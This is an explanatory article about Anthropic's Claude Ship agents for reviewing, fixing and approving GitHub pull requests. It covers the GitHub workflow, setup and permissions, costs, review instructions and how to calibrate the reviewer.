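# Claude Ship: Anthropic's agents for reviewing, fixing and approving pull requests

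## What Claude Ship is and where it enters the work on a pull request

Claude Ship is a set of three AI agents that work on pull requests on GitHub, the website where many software teams keep their code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a team discusses and checks before adding them to the main version of the code. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026. Its Code Review agent looks for faults in a pull request, PR Steward fixes them, and Claude Approvals can approve the result when the team's written policy allows it.

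Approving a pull request does not merge it, though. Merging adds the pull request's changes to the branch it targets, usually the main one, and GitHub's own rules still determine when that can happen. If a team has set no such rules, a pull request can be merged without approval from a colleague or Claude.

### From a branch to the main version

Suppose an online shop prints the wrong due date on any invoice it issues on the 31st of a month. A developer finds the cause and starts a branch, a separate version of the code that she can edit without affecting anyone else's work. She corrects two lines, adds a test, uploads ("pushes") the branch to GitHub and opens a pull request. This creates a page where her colleagues can compare the old lines with the new ones and comment on each.

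The first response to a pull request usually comes from continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on each proposed change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) lists what CI covers for the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with Claude: a scan for common mistakes, a check that data types match, tests on several platforms, and a trial build. Any failure blocks the merge. On the invoice fix, one old test fails because its writer copied the wrong date into it. The developer, who has already started on something else, comes back, corrects the test and pushes again, and CI starts over.

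Then a colleague reads the change. On GitHub, a reviewer can leave comments, request changes, or submit an approving review, which formally records that the reviewer accepts the change. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. This reviewer asks what happens in February, so the developer adds a case for it and waits for another review.

While she waits, someone else merges an edit to the same two lines into the main branch. This creates a merge conflict. Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, cannot combine the two edits by itself, so someone has to decide how the lines should read. The fix is a new change, so CI runs again, and if the team has set GitHub to discard approvals when new code arrives, the colleague has to approve again.

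Branch protection, the GitHub settings that guard a branch, determines what a pull request needs before it can merge. A team might require one or two approving reviews, or approval from someone the CODEOWNERS file lists as responsible for that part of the code. It can also mark particular automated checks as required, which means they must pass before GitHub allows the merge. A failure in any other check appears on the pull request page but doesn't block the merge.

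Once the conditions are met, the developer merges the fix. Busy teams often add a merge queue at this point. Wang says the Claude Code team's queue reruns the checks on the latest main version with the new change applied, which catches pairs of changes that each pass the checks alone but break when combined.

GitHub also has an auto-merge option, which a developer can switch on for a pull request in advance. GitHub then merges the pull request as soon as the last condition is met. If that condition is an approval, merging is still a separate step, but it can happen within seconds of the approval, without anyone taking another look.

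The developer spent minutes on her two-line change and perhaps a day on everything after it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes similar waits, in which a pull request can sit for hours until someone reviews it, fixes a failing test, resolves a conflict or gives the final approval. Claude Ship takes on all four tasks.

### The three agents

| Agent | Step it takes over | Status at launch |
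|---|---|---|
| Code Review | The first close reading, with comments on faults | Generally available |
| PR Steward | The return trips: review comments, failing checks, merge conflicts | Beta |
| Claude Approvals | Working out who must approve the change, and approving it where the policy allows | Beta |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) labels the whole bundle a beta, which is slightly misleading because Code Review was already generally available. The two agents still in beta are the ones that change a pull request's code or approve it.

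On the invoice fix, Code Review might have raised the question about February before any colleague looked at the pull request. PR Steward could then have corrected the old test and resolved the conflict while the developer did other work. After every push, it comments to explain what it changed and how to undo it, and she could have told it to stop. Claude Approvals would have compared the finished change with the team's approval policy, a file in the repository that specifies who must approve which changes. One team's policy might let Claude approve a two-line correction to a date, while another's might require a person to approve anything that touches invoices.

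Anthropic likens Claude Approvals to a smarter version of a CODEOWNERS file, which only matches people to parts of the code. An approval policy can also use Code Review's findings, or a model's answer to a question the team has written in plain language, such as how risky the change is. The policy can also waive human approval entirely.

Claude Ship does not replace branch protection. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge pull requests, and the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, tells teams to use branch protection to require the approvals they want before anything merges. The announcement is therefore imprecise when it says Claude Ship decides "what's ready to merge". If a team writes a careful policy but leaves its GitHub settings open, the policy is not enforced.

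### The service and the /ship command

Anthropic released Claude Ship together with a similarly named command, `/ship`. Claude Ship is a service for a whole team or organisation. Once an administrator turns it on, it starts work on the team's pull requests automatically, and it runs in Anthropic's cloud by default. `/ship` is a command that one developer types in Claude Code, and it runs in that developer's own session.

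*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes three commands that developers can use without administrator rights. With `/ship`, Claude opens a pull request in the developer's name, reviews it and keeps working on the feedback. The other two commands each do part of this work. `/code-review` looks for bugs before anyone else sees the code, and `/steward` looks after a pull request that is already open. `/ship` works even if the organisation hasn't turned on any of the agents.

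Osmani presents `/ship` as a way to try Claude Ship on one's own pull requests. The command finds and fixes problems but doesn't approve the pull request. Osmani leaves approval to the team's branch protection and, if the team adopts one, its policy file. A developer who runs `/ship` on the invoice fix therefore still needs whatever approval her team required before.

Because `/ship` needs no administrator, a team may already be reviewing pull requests that Claude opened and repaired before anyone has decided whether to adopt Claude Ship. Declining the service prevents the use of Claude Approvals, but Claude can still open and repair pull requests through `/ship`.

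### Why Anthropic built it

Most teams want a person to approve every change. Anthropic argues that this was easy while people wrote every line, but no longer is once agents write much of the code. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, similarly says that developers can generate code far faster than their teams can review it, so the queue of pull requests has become the bottleneck.

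In October 2026 Wang said that Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's own code. The number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September. Anthropic (2026) reported that the much larger repository holding most of the company's work averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September.

The last comparison, "more than tenfold", appears to set a record day in September against a monthly average, so it slightly overstates growth that is enormous either way. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), the software developer and blogger Simon Willison republished Anthropic's chart with the release dates of its models added. The daily count reaches about 17,000 in early September and peaks at 30,401 on 9 September. The chart also separates ordinary pull requests from change requests in Antique,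 a review system that Anthropic built for itself. Change requests had almost entirely replaced pull requests by mid-July, and most of the steep climb came after that. The chart is therefore good evidence that agents can multiply the number of changes a company makes, but weaker evidence about queues on GitHub, where Claude Ship works. The doubling on the Claude Code team is more relevant to those queues, since that team has its own repository and still counts its work in pull requests.

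An increase in the number of changes makes review worse only if people were reading them properly before, and there is some reason to doubt that they were. When Anthropic first released Code Review, it wrote that customers described developers as stretched thin and said many pull requests were only skimmed. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16 percent of Anthropic's own pull requests received substantive review comments before the company began using the tool, and 54 percent did afterwards. Many small changes deserve no comment, so the low figure doesn't prove careless reading, but the increase suggests that human reviewers had been overlooking things worth raising.

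Wang goes further, arguing that whether a human read the code is a poor proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check is best placed to catch it. Claude Approvals depends on this argument. For some changes the best check will be a test or an AI reviewer, and a person's attention is better spent elsewhere. The main qualification, in the same post, is that human time includes the hours people spend repairing what bad code breaks, so a team saves nothing if the time it cuts from reviewing goes into repairs. Review also spreads an understanding of the code among the people who work on it. An approval from Claude can shorten the queue, but the invoice developer's colleagues won't learn from it how due dates work.

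It is hard to say how much of this applies to other companies, because the numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the proposed solution and uses coding agents far more than most companies do. A team that opens a dozen pull requests a week may not have a long enough review queue to make automation worthwhile.

### From Code Review to Claude Ship

Anthropic first released Code Review as a research preview, an early version for customers to try. *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early* (Ticong, 2026) reported the release on 9 March 2026. Anthropic gave the same reason that it now gives for Claude Ship, which is that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and review had become the bottleneck. Code Review only left comments, and Anthropic wrote that approving a pull request was "still a human call".

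The documentation from the preview period also said that findings neither approved nor blocked a pull request, so teams' existing review process would stay intact. Claude could already do some of PR Steward's work before the launch. In a course for engineering teams, Anthropic described how a developer could tag `@claude` on a review comment to have Claude push a fix, while branch protection still required a code owner's approval. PR Steward also handles failing checks and merge conflicts, and it can start without being tagged.

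In September 2026 GitHub allowed its own assistant, Copilot, to approve pull requests. KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026), from a German technology site, treats Claude Approvals as Anthropic catching up. But Anthropic was using AI approval internally before it released the product. By mid-October, according to Wang, the Claude Code team had a model rate the risk of each change, and the rating determined whether zero, one or two people had to approve it. Some parts of the code always needed a person's approval. Claude Approvals offers customers a similar arrangement.

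Code Review left preview at about the same time. The exact day is uncertain, but *Anthropic's code review push looks useful* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary from 15 October, already discusses its general availability. Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November, eight and a half months after saying that approval was a matter for humans. Code Review still only comments on pull requests, while a separate agent can approve them. Anthropic advises customers to add the agents one at a time, so a team can use the reviewer and leave the approver switched off.

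## Who can use Claude Ship and what it costs

A developer can try `/ship` without asking an administrator, but only organisations on Anthropic's paid Claude Team and Claude Enterprise plans can use the service itself. An administrator then has to check where the company keeps its code and which privacy settings it uses in Claude, because either can make an agent unavailable. Anthropic charges for Code Review on top of the plan, and the bill depends heavily on how often reviews run.

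### Plan, code host and compliance settings

All three agents work with GitHub, but GitHub comes in several forms. Most teams use github.com, as do most large companies on the paid version, GitHub Enterprise Cloud. Some companies instead run GitHub on their own machines with GitHub Enterprise Server. Others pay GitHub to keep their code in a chosen region, such as the European Union, and reach it at an address ending in ghe.com.

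Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for the approval agent, lists support only for github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud. Code Review also works with self-hosted servers, but it connects to them over the internet, so the server needs a public address. A company that hosts its own code to keep it on a private network would lose that benefit.

It is unclear whether Code Review works for accounts on ghe.com. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, a help article from the preview period, excludes them. In mid-October claudenews wrote that Code Review did work for these accounts, although they couldn't get the promotional credits then on offer. That post was a comment on a news article and didn't report anyone trying it, so a company with a ghe.com address should ask Anthropic before making plans.

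The compliance settings matter most to companies with strict rules about data:

- Zero Data Retention means that Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's prompts and Claude's answers after processing them.
- The HIPAA configuration is for organisations that handle medical records under the American health privacy law of that name.
- With customer-managed encryption keys, the customer controls the keys that protect its stored data and can withdraw them.
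- The FERPA settings serve schools and universities, which have to protect student records under another American law.
- Access Transparency is a name that cloud companies generally use for a log of when their own staff open a customer's data.

| | Code Review | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server | Yes, with a public address | Not listed |
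| GitHub with data residency (ghe.com) | Not during the preview; unclear since | Unclear |
| Zero Data Retention | Not available | Not available |
| HIPAA configuration | Not available | Not available |
| Customer-managed encryption keys | No limit stated | Not available |
| FERPA settings | No limit stated | Organisation can't start it |
| Access Transparency | No limit stated | Organisation can't start it |

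Anthropic wrote the documentation behind the Code Review column before the agent left preview, so a blank there is only weak evidence that no limit exists. Neither column shows which limits apply to PR Steward. Its limits are probably no looser than Code Review's, since it reads and edits the same code that Code Review only comments on, but an administrator with any of these settings should confirm that with Anthropic.

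Anthropic's *Code Review* also warns healthcare companies that the agent falls outside Anthropic's business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires before a supplier handles medical data. Even for companies that use Claude through Amazon or Google, the reviews run on Anthropic's infrastructure and Anthropic bills for them.

An organisation that doesn't meet all of these requirements has other options. Developers on other plans can run `/code-review` from the terminal, and a team on GitLab, a rival to GitHub, can run Claude inside its own CI.

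### Who can switch each agent on

Only an Owner or Primary Owner of the Claude organisation can turn on Code Review. That person also needs permission to install apps in the company's GitHub organisation. In many companies, different people hold these permissions, so they may need to coordinate the setup. During the preview, an Owner couldn't create a custom role to delegate the job.

The Owner chooses which repositories to include and when reviews run in each. Anyone with write access to a repository can then request a review at any time by commenting `@claude review` on a pull request, and each of those comments costs money.

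An administrator also enables PR Steward in the Claude Ship settings. The product page recommends running it in Manual mode at first, where it acts on a pull request only after a developer comments `@claude steward`. Once the team trusts it, an administrator can set it to start by default. A developer can still stop it on a particular pull request with `@claude stop`.

Once an organisation has met the setup requirements for Claude Approvals, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's default branch (usually the main one) can turn the agent on there without an Owner's agreement. This is convenient for a team that wants to try a policy, but it also lets a developer with ordinary merge rights introduce an agent whose approving review may count towards GitHub's own requirements.

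An Owner can turn Claude Approvals off for the whole organisation, and it then stays off even if someone merges a policy file later. A cautious company would do this before anyone experiments, and allow the agent again once it has decided who should write policies. A company that leaves the agent available can control changes to the policy file by naming a small group in CODEOWNERS as owners of `.claude/approvals.yml` and having GitHub require their review.

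### Connecting Claude to GitHub

The agents reach a team's code through the Claude GitHub App. An administrator installs the app in the company's GitHub organisation, picks the repositories it can access, and accepts a list of permissions.

The app asks for more permissions than Code Review needs, because Anthropic uses the same app for several Claude features. Code Review reads the code, then posts comments and a check result on the pull request. According to the help article from the preview period, the app requests read and write access to contents (the code), issues and pull requests. A company that wants only comments therefore still installs an app that can change its files.

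PR Steward needs that access because it pushes fixes. For anyone not using it, the simplest precaution is to give the app access only to the repositories where Claude will work, instead of the whole organisation. Branch protection can also stop the app from pushing straight to the main branch.

If a large company restricts GitHub access to approved internet addresses, an administrator has to either allow installed apps' addresses to be approved automatically or add Anthropic's by hand. If the company manages its employees' GitHub accounts centrally, it may also have to authorise Claude for the whole enterprise before any repositories appear in the settings.

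### What each agent costs

Anthropic charges for Code Review by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A large pull request in a complicated codebase costs more to review than a small one. A pull request with many suspected faults also costs more, because Claude checks each fault before reporting it. Anthropic says a review costs $15 to $25 on average. The usage included in a Team or Enterprise plan does not cover reviews.

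Anthropic published that range with the preview in March 2026, and it was still in the documentation after an update in July. Since then Code Review has left preview, and each repository now has a choice of Quick, Standard or Deep reviews, which presumably differ in cost. Reviews have also become faster. They took 20 minutes on average during the preview, while claudenews mentions six to ten minutes in October. Faster reviews aren't necessarily cheaper, because several agents work on a review at once and the charge depends on how much they read and write. Still, the average cost in December 2026 may be quite different from the published range.

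The total cost depends as much on the number of reviews as on the price of each. An Owner can have Code Review run once when a developer opens a pull request, after every push, or only on request. In the invoice fix from the previous section, the developer pushed three more times after opening her pull request. Reviewing after every push would mean four reviews instead of one, or $60 to $100 at the average price. Her fix changed only two lines, so the reviews would probably cost less than that.

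PR Steward could increase the cost further, because each of its pushes would start another paid review if Code Review treats them like any other push. A team that uses both agents should start with one review per pull request and see how many pushes PR Steward makes.

Several rules help keep the bill down. Automatic reviews skip drafts, so pushes to a draft don't trigger them until the developer marks it ready. Code Review also ignores pull requests from forks, which are outside copies of a repository, until someone with write access asks for a review, so strangers can't run up an open-source project's bill by sending it changes. Before July 2026, the comment `@claude review` also triggered a review after each later push. It now requests a single review, and only `@claude review always` adds reviews after later pushes, although the older help article still describes the previous behaviour.

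There seems to be no published average price for PR Steward or Claude Approvals. It is also unclear whether Claude Approvals costs anything in observe mode, where it reports what it would decide but approves nothing. It might, since the agent still evaluates the pull request and posts its reasons, and Anthropic tells administrators to check how Claude Approvals changes billing before they add a policy file. Classifiers, the model's answers to a team's own questions, use tokens in either mode.

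A policy file can also change how many Code Reviews a team pays for. Anthropic's example policy includes a line to keep automatic reviews running, which suggests that leaving it out may stop some of them. If a team's bill falls after it adopts Claude Approvals, Claude might be reviewing less.

### Spending limits and free credits

An Owner can set a monthly spending limit for Code Review in the organisation's usage settings. When spending reaches the limit, Code Review skips the next review and leaves a comment on the pull request explaining why. The skipped review doesn't block the merge. If the limit is too low, Code Review won't check pull requests opened at the end of the month, and people have to notice the comment and read the code more carefully themselves.

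The limit applies to Code Review by name. Administrators shouldn't assume it covers the other two agents until they have seen how Anthropic lists them in the usage settings.

Anthropic is offering eligible Enterprise customers at least $10,000 in free Claude Ship credits if they claim them by 15 January 2027. At $15 to $25 each, $10,000 pays for roughly 400 to 670 reviews. The credits expire 30 days after the organisation claims them, so it makes sense to install the app and choose the repositories before claiming them.

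### A monthly budget for 200 pull requests

This budget is for a hypothetical team of ten developers who open 200 pull requests a month in total. Each pull request gets three more pushes after it opens, like the invoice fix. The only price used is the average for Code Review from the preview period.

| When reviews run | Reviews a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| On request, for one pull request in four | 50 | $750–1,250 |
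| Once, when the pull request opens | 200 | $3,000–5,000 |
| After every push | 800 | $12,000–20,000 |

The choice of trigger changes the bill sixteenfold. With one review per pull request, the team pays $300 to $500 per developer each month. Anthropic's undated guide to Claude Code, *Manage costs effectively*, puts that tool's average cost at $150 to $250 per developer per month across enterprise customers. At the preview price, reviewing each of this team's pull requests once could therefore cost about twice as much as using Claude Code to help write them. The review cost per developer would be lower on a team that opens fewer pull requests.

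If Claude Ship reviews each pull request once, at least half of the promotional credits would be left after the first month and would expire. $10,000 would last 15 to 25 days with a review after every push.

The budget doesn't include the subscription, PR Steward or Claude Approvals. The team can measure what the two agents cost by adding them to one repository, one at a time. It should pick a repository with ordinary traffic, because costs would look too low in a quiet one with mostly small fixes.

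In the first month, the team runs only Code Review, once per pull request, with a spending limit in place. The settings page shows the repository's average cost per review, which the team uses instead of the table's $15 to $25. In the second month, the team adds PR Steward in Manual mode and lists the pull requests PR Steward works on. Dividing any new PR Steward charge by the number of pull requests listed gives its cost per pull request. The team should count extra Code Reviews separately, since PR Steward's pushes may have caused them. In the third month, the team adds an approval policy in observe mode, first without classifiers and then with them, and checks whether either step produces a charge.

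These sums should use the bill from Anthropic, because the figures for each repository on the Code Review dashboard are estimates at list price, before discounts and credits, and cover only the reviews that Claude posted. If the trial runs on free credits, the team needs to record what each agent would have cost without them. Otherwise it won't learn the cost until a month after it has rolled the agents out to every repository.

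## Finding faults with Code Review

Code Review is a sensible tool to try first, because PR Steward and approval policies can both use its findings. A useful review has to catch serious faults without raising too many false alarms, and a team can adjust that balance through the settings and its own instructions.

### A review, step by step

The illustrative change below is a Python version of the online shop's invoice fix. Under the old code, an invoice issued on the 31st fell due on the 1st of the next month, which is far too early. Minus signs mark the old lines, and plus signs mark the developer's replacements.

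```diff
 def due_date(issued):
-    # Due on the same day next month
+    # Due on the same day next month, or the last day if it is shorter
     year = issued.year + issued.month // 12
     month = issued.month % 12 + 1
-    day = 1 if issued.day == 31 else issued.day
+    day = min(issued.day, 30)
     return date(year, month, day)
```

The new code turns day 31 into day 30. The developer tests it with an invoice issued on 31 August, gets 30 September, and CI passes. But an invoice issued on 31 January would now be due on 30 February, which doesn't exist, so Python raises an error and the shop can't issue the invoice.

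When a review starts, several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel. Each looks for a different kind of problem, such as a logic error, a security hole or an unusual input that the code handles badly. By default, they focus on bugs that would break the running product and ignore formatting and missing tests. In this example, one agent might flag the problem with January, while another flags that the code may request a thirteenth month for December invoices.

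Claude then tries to refute each suspicion by checking it against what the code does. Wang says that in the Claude Code team's process, several verifying agents vote on each finding. The check rules out the suspicion about December, because 12 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 0, so the month becomes 1 and the year goes up by one. The suspicion about January remains.

Finally, Claude removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each as a comment on the line concerned, with a summary of the whole review. According to Anthropic's product page, a finding states the problem, what triggers it and how to fix it, in a few sentences. A good finding on the invoice change would look like this:

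> **Important:** This line caps the day at 30, whatever the length of the next month. An invoice issued on 31 January gets the due date 30 February, which raises an error. Invoices issued on 31 July and 31 December fall due a day early. `min(issued.day, calendar.monthrange(year, month)[1])` would use the real length of the month instead.

A folded section under each finding explains why Claude flagged the problem and how it checked it.

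### Severity labels

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Important | A bug that the developer should fix before merging |
| Nit | A minor problem that is worth fixing but needn't delay the merge |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was in the code before this pull request |

The January fault is Important because the change makes things worse. The old code printed an invoice with the wrong date, and the new code prints no invoice. The same function has a Pre-existing bug, since the old code already tried to use 30 February for an invoice issued on 30 January. If the team's instructions told developers to use a shared date library, not using it would be a Nit.

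Pre-existing findings can be valuable. Anthropic reports that in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Code Review found a type mismatch next to the code a developer was changing. The mismatch silently wiped stored encryption keys every time the system synced. A person reviewing only the change would have had little reason to look there.

### Responding to findings

A developer can respond to a finding by pushing a fix, or dismiss it by resolving the comment's thread. Claude doesn't answer replies to its comments. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't affect the pull request, but Anthropic uses the ratings to tune the reviewer.

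If a developer pushes while a review is running, some findings may refer to lines that no longer exist. Claude lists those in the review summary. All the findings are listed in the details of the Claude Code Review check, which appears beside the CI results.

That check always ends with a neutral result, so even an Important finding doesn't block a merge. Wang says open findings do block merges on the Claude Code team. A customer can set up something similar, because the check's details end with a machine-readable count of findings at each severity. The customer can add a CI job that reads the count and fails if there are any Important findings, then make that job a required check on GitHub.

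Reviews that fail or time out also end with a neutral result, so the job should fail if it can't find the count. Otherwise it could treat a crashed review as a clean one. A new `@claude review` comment starts the review again.

### How thorough the review is and when it runs

Anthropic's launch announcement explains little about how Quick, Standard and Deep reviews differ. Qodex, a company that sells its own review tool, describes Quick as the lightest and cheapest, Standard as the default, and Deep as the most thorough and expensive. An Owner picks a level for the organisation and can set a different one for each repository.

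Standard is a sensible place to start. Deep is easier to justify for code that handles payments or logins, where one missed fault could cost more than many reviews. Quick may be enough for prototypes and internal tools. Each repository has only one level, but if it contains both kinds of code, the team can choose Deep and tell Claude to skip the files that matter least.

The timing of reviews affects both their cost and which faults Claude can find. If a review runs only when the pull request opens, it misses anything the developer breaks later. On the invoice fix, it would miss mistakes made in the February correction or while resolving the merge conflict. Reviewing after every push covers those changes, and Claude closes the threads for problems the developer has fixed.

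Reviewing every push can raise new points to argue about in each round. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Manual reviews avoid this and suit busy repositories, but someone has to remember to request them. A reasonable compromise is one automatic review at the start and a second on request just before merging if the code has changed much since the first.

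### Instructions in CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md

A team can give Claude instructions in two files. `CLAUDE.md` contains general project guidance, which Claude Code follows in all its work. Code Review treats a new violation of that guidance as a Nit, and it also points out when a change makes something in `CLAUDE.md` out of date.

`REVIEW.md` applies only to reviews. The agents that find and verify faults receive it directly, and those that rank and report findings consult it. The shop's file might look like this:

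```markdown
# Review instructions

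## Severity
Important: wrong amounts or dates on invoices, leaked customer data,
or errors that stop a customer from ordering.
Naming and style are Nit at most.

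## Limits
Post at most five Nits per review.
After the first review, post Important findings only.
Report Pre-existing bugs only in functions this pull request changes.

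## Skip
Generated files, and anything CI already checks.

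## Evidence
Cite the file and line for every claim about what code does.

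## Always check
Date calculations work in February and at the end of the year.
```

Most of these rules follow patterns that Anthropic recommends. The limit after the first review keeps a one-line fix from going through repeated reviews over style. The evidence rule is meant to prevent false alarms where Claude guesses what a function does from its name. The rule about Pre-existing bugs addresses a problem that InfoQ also mentions, a reviewer at Anthropic that spent most of its effort on old code, but it could have hidden the TrueNAS bug.

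Long, chatty reviews are another reason to write a `REVIEW.md`. *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews* (mergesort, 2026) parodies a rambling review of a pull request that changes one string, and uses the file to make Claude less talkative. The parody seems to be about Claude's general GitHub integration, not the managed service, but the same instructions should help with both.

Claude may not follow every rule in `REVIEW.md`. In August 2026, Anthropic described the file in its documentation as the highest-priority instructions, overriding the default guidance. By late October, Anthropic said that the agents receive the file alongside that guidance. Anthropic also warns that a long file dilutes the rules that matter most, so general background belongs in `CLAUDE.md`.

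In its course for engineering teams, Anthropic has the tech lead write `REVIEW.md` and suggests checking each change against the specification and plan as well as looking for bugs. This could catch bug-free code that does the wrong thing, but only if the team keeps those documents up to date.

Developers can't relax the review rules for a pull request by editing `REVIEW.md` in it. According to Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026), a post on a programming blog written by an AI agent, the managed service reads the file from the base or default branch and ignores the pull request's version. GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) announced that Copilot would instead read custom instructions from the pull request's own branch. This makes new instructions easier to test but also lets the author of a change influence how Copilot reviews it.

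### Reviewing code locally with /code-review

A developer can also look for faults before opening a pull request by typing `/code-review` in Claude Code. The command reviews the branch's new commits and any uncommitted changes, or another target such as a single file or an existing pull request. It runs in the background and reports its findings in the developer's session.

| Command | What it does |
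|---|---|
| `/code-review low` | Reports only the findings Claude is most confident in |
| `/code-review high` | Looks more broadly and includes less certain findings |
| `/code-review --fix` | Applies fixes to the developer's files after the review |
| `/code-review --comment 1234` | Posts the findings on pull request 1234 |
| `/code-review ultra` | Runs a deeper review in Anthropic's cloud |

The effort levels go from `low` to `max`. Low effort suits a quick check between edits, when false alarms are most annoying. Higher effort makes more sense before merging a risky change, when the developer has time to check doubtful findings. The last level the developer typed stays in effect, even in later sessions, so someone who used `low` on a spelling correction will also get `low` when reviewing a payment change unless they set the level again.

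`--fix` saves time on simple faults, but if the review ran in the background, Claude Code's `/rewind` command may not undo the edits `--fix` made. Osmani recommends committing first so that the developer can restore the earlier version with Git.

The `ultra` review needs a Claude login, and Anthropic may bill for it separately from the plan. If a developer gives it a pull request number, the cloud machine downloads the code from github.com, using the GitHub account connected to their Claude account. Anthropic doesn't support this for self-hosted GitHub servers, but developers who use those servers can run `ultra` on their local branch, which uploads their working files to the cloud.

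Before Claude Code 2.1.333, published on 30 November 2026, the local command ignored `REVIEW.md`. A developer could clear every local finding and then get different ones on the pull request, because the two reviews followed different rules. Local reviews now follow the main `REVIEW.md` on the default branch, according to the release note quoted by Start Debugging. Anthropic's guides still described the old behaviour when Start Debugging published its post. Developers on older versions need to update, and everyone has to merge changes to `REVIEW.md` before a local review will use them. The note doesn't mention `REVIEW.md` files in subfolders, which the managed service also reads.

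### Calibrating the reviewer

Before relying on Code Review, a team should test it on old pull requests with known faults, because its comments on new ones don't show what Claude missed. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes a second model reviewing 51 changes that Claude had passed and finding a serious bug in 29 of them. This is one developer's log and may not represent ordinary changes, but it's a good reason to measure how many faults Claude misses.

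1. Collect pull requests that the team later had to revert or repair, and write down the fault in each. Add some that have caused no trouble.
2. Set aside about a third of them for a final test.
3. Recreate the pull requests in a private copy of the repository. Leave out the later fixes and any discussion of them, so that Claude can't find the answers there.
4. Review them all at the level the team plans to use. Have someone who knows the code sort the Important findings into real faults and false alarms, then list the known faults that Claude missed. A comment on the right line doesn't count unless it identifies the fault.
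5. Look for patterns in the false alarms and misses, change `REVIEW.md` on the copy's base and default branches, and review the same pull requests again.
6. Use the final instructions on the pull requests set aside in step 2.

The local command is convenient for trying early versions of the instructions. The final test should use the managed service, since that's what the team will rely on.

Suppose a team tunes its instructions on 30 pull requests, 20 of which have one known fault each. It sets aside another 15, 10 of which also have one known fault each. All the numbers in this table are invented.

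| Important findings | First run | After changing REVIEW.md | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults found | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Known faults missed | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Other real faults found | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| False alarms | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Findings that were real | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 24 (83%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Share of known faults found | 70% | 80% | 70% |

In the first run, Claude reports 30 Important findings. Of these, 14 match known faults and 4 are real faults that nobody had noticed, so 18 of the 30 (60 percent) are real. The 4 new faults don't count towards the share of known faults found, because the team doesn't know how many unknown faults the code contains.

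The team then reads the 12 false alarms. Seven came from guesses based on function names, and three were about generated files, so the team adds one rule that requires evidence for each finding and another that skips generated files. Three of the six misses involved database queries that could return another customer's data. The team adds a rule to check for this, and Claude finds two of the three in the second run.

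In the final test, the share of findings that are real falls from 83 to 71 percent, and Claude finds 70 percent of the known faults, the same as in the first run. Some of the improvement probably came from fitting the rules to the first 30 pull requests. But the final test has only ten known faults, so finding one more or one fewer would change the share found by ten percentage points. The team could run the original instructions on the same 15 pull requests to see whether the new instructions help at all.

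Two-thirds of the pull requests in this test had a known fault. Faults are probably far less common in ordinary work, so a larger share of the findings on new pull requests will be false alarms. The team should therefore keep sorting findings during the first month of live use, and repeat the test when it changes the review level or Anthropic changes the model.

How good the results need to be depends on how the team uses them. If a colleague still reads every change, a reviewer that finds 70 percent of known faults is useful. If the team skips that reading when the automated review finds nothing, there may be nobody looking for the other 30 percent. False alarms matter more to a team that blocks merges on Important findings, because each one can hold up a good change.

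## Having Claude fix a pull request with PR Steward and /ship

After Code Review finds faults in a pull request, someone has to fix them. PR Steward can do this for a whole team's pull requests, and `/ship` does it for one developer's. Both push new code while the developer works on something else. She still has to check that code before it merges, so the tools save her time only if checking a fix is quicker than making it.

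### What PR Steward responds to

Anthropic built PR Steward to keep pull requests "green", meaning all their checks pass. It starts working when a check fails, a merge conflict appears, or feedback arrives from Code Review, another review tool or a colleague. According to Anthropic's product page, PR Steward also keeps pull requests up to date as the main branch changes.

These invented examples show what each event could involve on the invoice fix:

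| Event | Repair |
|---|---|
| A CI check fails | An old test expects the wrong date, so Claude corrects the test |
| Code Review posts a finding | An invoice from 31 January falls due on 30 February, so Claude uses the real length of the month |
| Another review tool comments | A security scanner objects to an outdated date library, so Claude updates it |
| A colleague comments | She asks for a test that covers leap years, so Claude adds one |
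| A merge conflict appears | Someone else has edited the same two lines, so Claude combines the edits |
| The main branch changes without a conflict | Claude brings the branch up to date, and CI checks the combined code |

For each repair, PR Steward edits the branch, saves the edit as a commit (one step in the branch's history) and pushes it to GitHub. It then comments on the pull request to explain what it changed and how to undo it. The push starts CI again, which may give PR Steward something else to fix.

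A developer with her own copy of the branch has to download these commits with `git pull` before she can push again. If she force-pushes instead, she will remove Claude's fixes from the branch.

If she wants to undo a repair, she should stop PR Steward first. Undoing the commit brings back the original failure, and PR Steward may repair it the same way again if it is still watching.

Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship To Help Developers Ship Code Faster* (2026), a Reuters report, also notes. But GitHub doesn't enforce this. The Claude GitHub App can write to the repository, and GitHub lets an app with that permission merge a pull request unless a rule prevents it, so a team that wants a guarantee needs branch protection.

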